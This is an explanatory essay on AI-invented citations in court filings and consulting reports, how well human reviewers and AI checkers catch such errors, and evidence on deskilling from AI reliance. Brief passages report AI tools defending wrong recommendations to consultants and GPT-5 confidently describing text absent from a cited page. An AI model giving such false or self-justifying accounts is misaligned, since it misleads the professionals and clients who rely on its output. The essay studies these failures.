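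The High Court held a further hearing in May 2025 on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) by Kingsley Napley, the Law Centre's lawyers. The court decided not to begin proceedings but referred the barrister to her regulator. It dealt with a second case, against Qatar National Bank, at the same time and used the judgment to give guidance to the whole profession.

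### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material that AI invented, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. On 12 October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill counted 2,184 entries worldwide, of which 1,492 came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Vaquill sells to lawyers who worry about this problem, but anyone can download the data and repeat the count.

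Some of the entries record only a warning, though people often describe them all as sanctions. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries that involve American lawyers.

American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The whole list has grown more steadily of late. It had 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, which is about five new entries a day in both periods. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or five a day may be roughly what Charlotin has time to add. He told Bloomberg Government that keeping the list was "starting to feel a bit too much".

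In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, identified 129 firms and public offices involved in 114 American cases from the database, up to October 2025. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The invented material came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days.

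These figures do not establish that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn points out that small practices dominate the American profession, and since she counted firms, a 90% share might be close to what one would see if every firm ran the same risk. But large firms file many more documents each, so small firms probably do have more failures per filing. This may be partly because they have fewer ways to check their work. Feldman had cancelled his research subscription, Schwartz's was limited, and a lawyer who practises alone has no colleague to check her brief. Large firms may also be better at catching fake citations before filing.

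Most of the recorded cases don't identify the AI tool used. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named one, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger count, 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the 117 that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may simply reflect how many lawyers use it, since it was also well ahead in the Texas survey.

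### A report for the Australian government

Consultants' work rarely goes before a judge, so their errors come to light in other ways. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. The department had agreed to pay A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

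The department said that the recommendations had not changed. The consultants may have drawn their conclusions from interviews and the system itself and added the references afterwards, which would be reassuring. It is equally possible that nobody reconsidered conclusions that rested partly on works that did not exist, and an outsider cannot tell which happened. Williams made a point similar to the department's in *Withers*, where she stressed that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were not. The judge gave her no credit for this and used another court's phrase to describe it, a "stroke of pure luck".

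Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, cites recent AI hallucinations at large firms to support concerns about AI in auditing. These cases show that a large firm's reviewers can miss an invented reference. Rudge could catch Deloitte's errors because the government had published the report and he knew the field. Most consulting reports, however, go to one client, who often has a reason to keep them private, and almost nobody outside an audit firm sees the file behind an audit opinion. A lack of similar scandals in auditing would therefore be weak evidence that auditors are more careful.

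### Errors that stay hidden

An error appears in Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the judge hears of it and writes about it at some length, and Charlotin finds the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian's account of reading many of these decisions, calls it "somewhat chilling" that they cover only people who got caught and whose court reported the error.

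Invented cases pass these stages more easily than misread cases or omissions, because anyone who looks up the citation will find either nothing or a different case. Omissions, such as a tool's failure to mention the leading case, are outside the database's scope anyway because they involve no invented material.

Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI. Ten cite an invented case, and 40 leave out a decision that should have changed the argument. If opponents and judges notice eight of the invented cases and two of the omissions, invented cases will appear in published decisions four times as often as omissions, even though omissions were four times as common. These numbers are made up, but published decisions would overstate the share of invented cases whenever they are much easier to notice than omissions.

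Some decisions hint at errors that are harder to notice than invented cases. Avianca's lawyers said that the few cases they could find in Mata's papers did not support the points for which he cited them, and Charlotin's entry lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten invented ones. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four cases that did not exist and who, the federal judge found, misrepresented the significance of seven others. In both lawsuits, the invented cases gave people a reason to read the rest of the brief closely. A brief with seven misread cases and no invented ones might have passed without comment. Some of those misreadings could have been the lawyer's own, since lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had AI.

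Nobody counts the AI-assisted work that was sound, either. The 587 American entries could come from a few hundred thousand filings or from many millions, and the risk in a typical filing depends on which. A rise in the entries could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started to look. Reading every citation in a random sample of filings, not just looking it up, would be much more informative. Butler Snow paid for a similar review of its own work, though it had a strong interest in the result.

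The tax adviser's memo would probably never appear in any such record. If it gives a wrong filing date, the client may find out when the penalty arrives, and he and the adviser will probably settle privately. If it leaves out a relief that would have saved the client money, he pays the extra tax and has no reason to think anything went wrong.

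## What makes human review catch more errors?

A client who never learns that he missed a tax relief cannot complain, so the adviser has to catch the error before she signs. The number of errors that reach clients depends on how many the AI tool makes and what share of them the adviser catches. A tool that makes fewer errors may lead her to catch a smaller share.

### A better tool with a worse reviewer

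Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI tool gets 5% of claims wrong, that its errors are independent, and that the adviser checking its work catches 80% of them. She then misses errors in 1% of claims (0.05 × 0.20), and a 40-claim memo has a 33% chance of containing at least one missed error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Now suppose her firm buys a better tool that gets only 1% of claims wrong. Because she rarely finds a mistake, she reads less closely and catches only 40% of errors. She then misses errors in 0.6% of claims (0.01 × 0.60), so the chance that the memo contains a missed error still falls, to 21% (1 − 0.994⁴⁰).

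| | Old tool | Better tool | Better tool, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the tool gets wrong | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors the adviser catches | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Errors left in 100 memos | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Chance that a memo has at least one | 33% | 21% | 33% |

She now misses 60% of errors instead of 20%, yet her clients are safer. Even if she stopped reviewing, her memos would be no riskier than when she carefully reviewed the old tool's work.

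A reviewer's catch rate could fall when her firm switches to a better AI tool, even if she reviews as well as before. Suppose she always catches 90% of invented citations and 40% of misread cases. If four-fifths of the old tool's errors were invented citations and the rest were misread cases, she caught 80% of its errors overall. If the new tool misreads cases as often but no longer invents citations, she catches 40%. A firm that looked only at the two catch rates might conclude that she had become careless.

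If the reviewer has in fact relaxed, the danger lies in subjects where the better tool does badly. If it gets 5% of claims wrong there and she still catches only 40% of the errors, the chance that at least one error gets past her rises to 70%, about twice what it was with the old tool.

A newer tool is not always more accurate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight successive versions of ChatGPT's default model draft documents from the same 92 legal prompts and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, and a firm cannot assume that each one will make fewer of these errors.

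### Looking for what is missing

These calculations cover only the 40 claims in the memo. The adviser would have to redo the work to find anything the memo leaves out, as Williams argued.

A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted memo can redo part of the research. She might pick the issue with the most money at stake and research it herself without looking at the draft. If she finds eight relevant authorities and the memo cites only six of them, she has found two omissions and has reason to suspect others. If the memo cites all eight, she learns less, because she and the tool are both likely to find the famous cases and may both miss an obscure one.

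Williams lists five options for a lawyer when checking an AI tool's output takes a lot of work. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can check, check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Time pressure pushes advisers towards the last option.

### The verification-value paradox

Checking AI output takes time, and saving time is a major reason to use AI. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the greater the need to check its output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already advised lawyers to weigh the work of checking generated text against the work of writing it the traditional way.

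Suppose the adviser would need six hours to write her memo unaided. With the tool, she spends an hour on instructions and editing, so she can spend up to five hours checking before she loses time overall. That is 7.5 minutes for each of the 40 claims. If 25 of the claims are dates and figures that take two minutes each to check, and 15 are about court decisions that take 15 minutes each, checking takes four hours and 35 minutes, and she saves 25 minutes. If she also spends an hour looking for omissions, the memo takes 35 minutes longer than it would have without the tool.

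*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. It also argues that lawyers have always had to check juniors' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. A reader answered that confirming an invented case does not exist can take a long time, and that lawyers must also check for whatever the tool left out.

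Much of this checking is not extra work, because the adviser would have read the 15 decisions anyway if she had written the memo herself. The six hours already include that reading. The tool saves her the searching and drafting. The paradox is therefore strongest when most of the work is reading, and weaker when writing takes the most time.

The Minnesota trial is some evidence against the strong form of the paradox, because the students with Gemini saved time even though they were told to check its answer. But they had only a few pages to check and never had to search for a missing case. Above the Law quotes Yuvaraj's conclusion that the net value of AI to legal practice is "grossly overestimated". That is a strong claim to make without timings, and he calls the paradox a hypothesis in a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

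Checking may become slower as models change. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT cited more cases per document, and less prominent ones. Other decisions had cited the typical GPT-3.5 case more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. A less prominent case may suit the client's facts better, but the adviser is less likely to know it already.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

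If checking everything is impractical, the adviser could try to review more effectively. Earlier experiments suggested, but did not test, that people are better at resisting wrong answers when they have formed their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think.

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to choose for themselves before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive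 forcing functions".

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The results of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports slowing people down in general more than it supports having them decide first.

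Accuracy across all the meals barely changed. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have added almost five points overall, so people using the forcing designs probably lost most of it by making more mistakes when the AI was right. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time instead of 25%, the same pattern would lower their overall accuracy.

Unlike these participants, who had to guess who was right when they disagreed with the AI, the tax adviser can open the statute when she disagrees with the draft. A mistaken suspicion therefore takes her a few minutes to check and need not become an error in the memo. Writing down her own view first would mainly help her choose which claims to check. It might also reveal an omission, if she lists an issue that the draft never mentions.

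Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more someone liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A firm that chooses software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that misleads them most. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with the forcing designs on the full task, which included picking the best replacement. On finding the ingredient alone, they and people who don't enjoy such thinking improved by similar amounts.

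There is less evidence about professionals. The pathologists had all given their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and some still switched from right answers to its wrong ones. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure in which the accountant records an estimate, sees the AI's answer with links to its sources, checks the evidence and then records a conclusion with reasons. They have not tested whether it improves judgement. They warn that an accountant may stick to a mistaken first estimate, and that compulsory checks can become a formality.

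### Explanations that are easy to check

Many designers have hoped that people would catch more errors if the AI explained its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies seemed to confirm this only because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one of those studies, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, people with the AI's help classified 75% correctly, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations had improved people's accuracy, but the AI was still more accurate on its own than with people involved.

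Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either alone, so human review helped. But explaining the AI's answer did not significantly improve results compared with showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

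In a smaller pilot with beer reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Also highlighting the words that supported the opposite verdict made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, presumably because they noticed the other side. But people who saw both sets of words did worse overall than those who saw only one.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants decide whether to accept a simulated AI's answer about the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer to a difficult maze much easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, and that an explanation helps if it lowers the effort.

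The two results are compatible. A reader can check a marked path through a maze by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the verdict is right. A link that opens the right paragraph of a judgment makes the AI's answer easy for the adviser to check, as the marked path does, while an extra paragraph on why the judgment is relevant gives her more to check. The assistant for default judgments had links of this kind.

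An explanation can also be false. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models could tell if the cited page of a judgment supported the sentence that cited it. In one example, a sentence about reading statements in context cited a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation, with an explanation that the page "explicitly says" something close to the sentence. For about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed, GPT-5 similarly described text that was not on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have been more confident in a bad citation.

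### Does being accountable help?

If people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort, having to answer for mistakes should make them check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Making them answer for other parts of the job did not have the same effect.

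An adviser's signature may not create the kind of accountability that worked for the students. It makes her answerable for accuracy, but if her firm looks at her billed hours every week and rarely checks whether her memos were right, in practice she answers mainly for speed. She may also never hear about a mistake, whereas the students expected to explain themselves soon after doing the work.

Extra accountability may help less when people are already highly accountable. In a similar 1998 test by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

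Recent results on financial incentives are also mixed. A bonus did not help the workers who checked emissions figures, but payment combined with immediate feedback helped the Wharton participants reject wrong answers. Who will judge the work also matters. In the goodwill experiment, the auditors answered to a partner, and the partner's wish for less scepticism could push them towards a bad valuation.

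In court work, accountability includes the threat of punishment. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because the consequences of not checking are worse than the effort of checking. Liu and colleagues point instead to more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number that rises every year, and to judges who wrote that lighter sanctions had failed to deter lawyers. Both could be right, since more lawyers use AI each year. But the threat works mainly against invented cases, and it gives advisers little reason to look for omissions that nobody will notice.

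Huang and colleagues separate two reasons for having a person sign. Someone may have to be responsible whatever the effect on quality, and that person's involvement may also improve the judgement. The second reason needs to be tested by experiment. Results so far suggest that accountability helps when people expect somebody to check the accuracy of their decisions, and that having them sign does not guarantee they will expect this.

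### Planting errors on purpose

A firm could create that expectation by testing its reviewers. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many of the fakes they catch. A law firm could alter a date or a holding in some drafts before the reviewer sees them, then reveal and undo the change after the review. It could also delete a correct paragraph to test whether reviewers notice omissions.

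Planted errors would give reviewers the quick feedback they seldom get from clients, and would let the firm estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer finds seven of ten planted errors across a batch of memos, along with 14 real ones. If the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the 14 are about 70% of all the real errors, so there were about 20 and about six remain. Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, since finding seven is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. A firm would get a more precise estimate by combining results from many memos.

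Realistic errors are difficult to make. Verma asked a language model to introduce subtle ones, but it often changed text unrelated to the citation. Liu and colleagues found that misstatements of what a case held were the hardest kind to plant, though these are among the errors a firm would most want its reviewers to catch. If a firm plants mostly wrong dates, it will mainly measure how well its staff check dates. Planting errors also takes up paid time, and one that reached a client would be hard to explain. The case for using the method in law and accounting rests mainly on the analogy with airports, so a firm would be wise to try it on closed files first.

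### Checking outside the chat, and with a second AI

After GPT-4 defended its wrong recommendations to the BCG consultants, Walsh advised professionals to check facts outside the chat and firms to run separate AI "judge agents" that criticise the output. Walsh reports no test of either idea. The case for checking outside the chat is still strong, because the text of a judgment or statute does not depend on the AI's draft.

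Looking a case up in a database is the easiest of these checks, but a missing entry is weak evidence of a false citation if the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues used CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, which returned no result for 132 of the correct citations in their test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. A lawyer without a commercial subscription has the same problem, and page numbers for many cases are available only from paid services.

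A lookup also cannot show whether a real case supports the argument. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short legal texts to test whether AI could do this check. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when generated text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were language models' summaries of holdings, and most of these summaries were wrong.

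GPT-5, running as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of the errors, the highest share of any system tested. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, so it raised about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Code, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the set contained an error, far more than in most lawyers' work, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in practice.

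GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the free sources often lack page numbers. In the categories the researchers examined, more than a third of its misses happened because it reached the limit of 30 steps per excerpt. A full brief, which may contain hundreds of citations, would need many more steps. But the agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

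Verma gave models the text of the cited page so they didn't have to search for it. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs, and either replaced the case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. Across 14 versions and settings of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37–61% of wrong page numbers in citations from court opinions and 52–83% in those from briefs. A wrong page number is often a minor error, since the case may well support the point on another page. The result matters more because it suggests that the models were accepting pages on the right topic without checking their contents.

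When Verma gave GPT-5 stricter instructions to confirm that the page contained the quoted words and supported the specific claim, it caught 69% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 56%, but it also rejected 17% of the sound citations instead of 12%. Larger models were not reliably better. Models newer than any in these two tests are now on sale and may do better, but a firm would have to test them to know.

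Even an imperfect checker could weaken the verification-value paradox. Suppose a brief has 40 citations to particular pages, two of them wrong, and the checker performs as well as GPT-5.4 did on briefs when Verma let it reason at length. It would flag 82% of wrong citations and 14.4% of sound ones, which on average means one or two of the errors and five or six sound citations. The lawyer would read about seven pages instead of 40. But there is a 33% chance that the checker would miss at least one of the two errors, and if most of its flags are false alarms, she may start to ignore them, as auditors did with their analytic tools.

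### When both reviewers miss the same thing

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Bansal and colleagues note that even an inaccurate partner can help if its errors are independent. Suppose the adviser misses 60% of the tool's errors and an AI checker misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 12% of the errors get past both (0.60 × 0.20). If the checker misses only errors that the adviser would also miss, 20% get past both, and her review catches nothing that the checker missed.

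The same problem arises between the tool that wrote the draft and the one that checks it. If both learned from similar text, both may accept an outdated rule that appears on thousands of websites. All of the models in Verma's test did worst on wrong pages, which suggests a common weakness, but he did not report whether they missed the same citations. A checker from a different company may help, but giving the checker the text of the statute probably helps more, because the first tool may not have used that evidence.

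The checkers in both tests examined citations that were already on the page, so the results don't show how well checkers catch omissions. A firm could redo the work inexpensively by having a second tool research the question from scratch, without seeing the draft, and comparing the two lists of authorities. A case on only one list would be worth checking, though the comparison wouldn't reveal a case that both tools missed.

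Checking software can also make the human reviewer lazier. In the example with the better tool, the adviser's memos had a 21% chance of containing an error. If she kept catching 40% of the errors and the software independently caught 80%, the chance would fall to about 5%. If she left the checking to the software, it would fall only to about 8%. That is still much lower than 21%, but the client could infer little from her signature about how carefully she had read the memo.

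### Spending a limited hour

These calculations treat all errors equally, but some errors have worse consequences than others. Williams divides the risk into how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. The adviser can use rough guesses about each to decide what to check first.

Suppose a filing date has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong date would cost the client $20,000. Checking it prevents an expected loss of $200 and takes two minutes, so each minute is worth $100 to the client. Suppose also that a court decision has a 3% chance of being misread, at a cost of $10,000. Reading the decision prevents an expected loss of $300 but takes 15 minutes, so each minute is worth $20. If the memo has a 2% chance of omitting a relief worth $100,000, and an hour's search would find the omitted relief half the time, each minute of searching is worth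 about $17.

She should therefore check the date first, although she may find the court decision more interesting. Searching for a missing relief is worth nearly as much per minute as reading the decision, even though nothing in the draft prompts her to look. At $300 an hour, the client would pay $5 a minute for any of these checks, so on these numbers he should want her to do them all, even if they use up all the time the tool saved.

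## Does relying on AI tools weaken professional judgement?

A tax adviser who has filed returns herself knows the consequences of a wrong filing date, so she checks the date first when she reviews an AI-drafted memo. A trainee who joins her firm this year may never write a tax memo from scratch. In ten years he will be reviewing AI-drafted memos, and he may not know which parts to question.

Holmstrom and Peters write in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that auditors learn judgement on the job, starting with early-career tasks that are also prime candidates for automation. In AAT Comment's *What does the rise of AI mean for entry-level roles?*, Alistair Main, who heads assurance at the accounting firm Duncan & Toplis, calls training the next generation the biggest challenge. A firm that automates junior work saves money at once, but any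 resulting loss of judgement would appear only when its juniors become reviewers.

Relying on AI tools could weaken professional judgement in several ways. An expert may lose a skill she no longer uses, a beginner may never acquire it, and anyone who has the skill may stop trying as hard. Most of the good evidence on all three effects comes from outside law and accounting.

### A prediction from 1998

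Accounting researchers predicted deskilling long before language models. Arnold and Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998, partly to explain why large firms had abandoned "intelligent" systems that could have cut their labour costs (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025, *AI Use in Auditing*). According to the theory, people rely more on a system when the task is complex, when they know the system well and when it works through a problem much as they do, and less when they are expert in the task. The theory also predicts that reliance erodes expertise, so someone who starts with little may rely more, learn less and rely more again.

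In 2023, Sutton and colleagues extended the theory to include system design. They argue that heavy use of a system whose workings are hard to see weakens people's understanding of the subject itself.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic review evidence from older audit software. Seow (2011) found that novices who had to explore for themselves identified more weaknesses in a company's controls than those who relied on a system. Dowling and Leech (2014) found that novice auditors whose software led them through the work felt they were better auditors, because the tasks had become easy. In a study by Asatiani and colleagues (2020), people who had done a task with a system could no longer do it when the system was withdrawn.

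That software mostly guided users through set steps. A generative assistant can do the whole task, which may be worse for learning. But it can also answer a trainee's questions, which the old software could not.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly audit partners and managers, about current AI tools. The interviewees' firms limited the tools to narrow tasks, generally kept them optional and trained junior staff to use them. The interviews are better evidence of what firms intend than of whether the tools harm junior staff, because partners who have invested in a tool are not the best judges of that.

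### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to search the bowel for growths. The clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

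The study covered 1,443 unaided procedures, and the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. It was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Its percentages are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

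| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4%, while still using AI in other procedures |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappears in an analysis that adjusts for differences between doctors, because three of the doctors with low rates did few procedures in the last phase.

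Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, of up to about five points.

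A lawyer who uses AI most days and occasionally works without it is in the same position as the Polish doctors. Even if the loss of skill lasts only as long as she keeps using AI, that doesn't help her much, because she will still have the tool. But colonoscopy depends on watching a moving image, and Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. An auditor scanning a ledger for odd entries might develop a similar habit. Knowing how two tax rules interact is a different kind of skill, and neither study measured anything like it.

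### Learning something new with AI

The experiment most relevant to beginners involved computer programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code they had not used before. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

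The programmers who had AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, the AI developer whose fellowship programme supported the work. Anthropic sells coding tools, so the result is unfavourable to its own products. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the part of programming closest to a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz, partly because they expected it to matter less as AI tools spread, so the skills that suffered were ones people need to supervise AI.

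They also watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns of work. In three, people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the code, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. This is suggestive, but each pattern had only about four people, and they chose how to work. People who were better at programming, or more curious, may have asked better questions.

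Participants were told to work as fast as they could and took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show what happens over a year of use. InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic, Tom Smykowski, who argues that the experiment measures the effect on learning new things, not on programmers in general. That limits what it implies for a partner working in her own field, but less so for a first-year associate, for whom almost everything is new.

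Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. The Minnesota law students also wrote better unaided memos after using Gemini, though they could refer to their earlier memos.

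The evidence on consultants is less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which Wiles and colleagues gave BCG consultants GPT-4 for data science problems. Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new technical abilities did not last once they lost access to it. The consultants were not data scientists to begin with, so they had not lost an existing skill. They had produced data science work without learning much data science, as a tax trainee might produce memos without learning much tax.

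How people use the tool seems to matter a good deal, but in most of these studies participants chose how to use it themselves. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) cites evidence that a version designed to give students hints instead of answers reduced the harm. A law firm could buy such a tool for its trainees, but an associate on a deadline and the partner waiting for the work both want a finished memo rather than hints.

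### Giving up sooner

Grace Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in total on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts the average harm to unaided performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

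Liu thinks people come to expect immediate answers. People may also just be annoyed at losing a tool halfway through, which rarely happens to lawyers at work. But lawyers still do much of their review without AI. If AI has made a lawyer less patient, she may stop reading on page 12 of a 60-page judgment and miss the point that matters on page 40.

Holmstrom and Peters have designed two experiments to test whether something similar happens to auditors. They start from self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel in control, competent and connected to others. An auditor who prompts AI to do an audit procedure may feel less of all three. In the first experiment, junior auditors would either work on a company's allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt generative AI to do it, and then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors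 would do the same and then move on to a different audit task, to show whether their judgement had suffered. Some would first rank a list of reasons for finding work rewarding, to test whether this protects them.

This is a proposal, and Holmstrom and Peters do not appear to have published results from either experiment. The prediction about the second task is the most interesting, because a firm that measured only the automated task would see the time saved and miss any harm to the rest of the audit.

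The nearest evidence so far is programmers' reports about their own work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported less deep focus, less control over the design of their code and fewer conversations with peers about problems when they worked with AI. This fits the theory fairly well, but they also reported almost no change in how often they solved hard problems independently, and none of this shows that their work got worse.

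### What surveys can show

Many professionals believe AI is weakening juniors' skills. LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* (2026) surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland. Of these, 72% were concerned that juniors who use AI would struggle to develop legal reasoning, and 69% that new lawyers lacked the skills to verify sources. Only 2% thought AI mainly strengthened learning.

These are opinions about juniors, and nobody tested the juniors themselves. Elsewhere on the same page, LexisNexis presents the 72% as evidence of the "biggest skills gap" among junior lawyers, which treats a worry about the future as a present fact. Legal Cheek's headline, *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers’ judgement*, goes further. The LexisNexis page also recommends that juniors treat AI as a "thinking partner" and names the company's own AI product.

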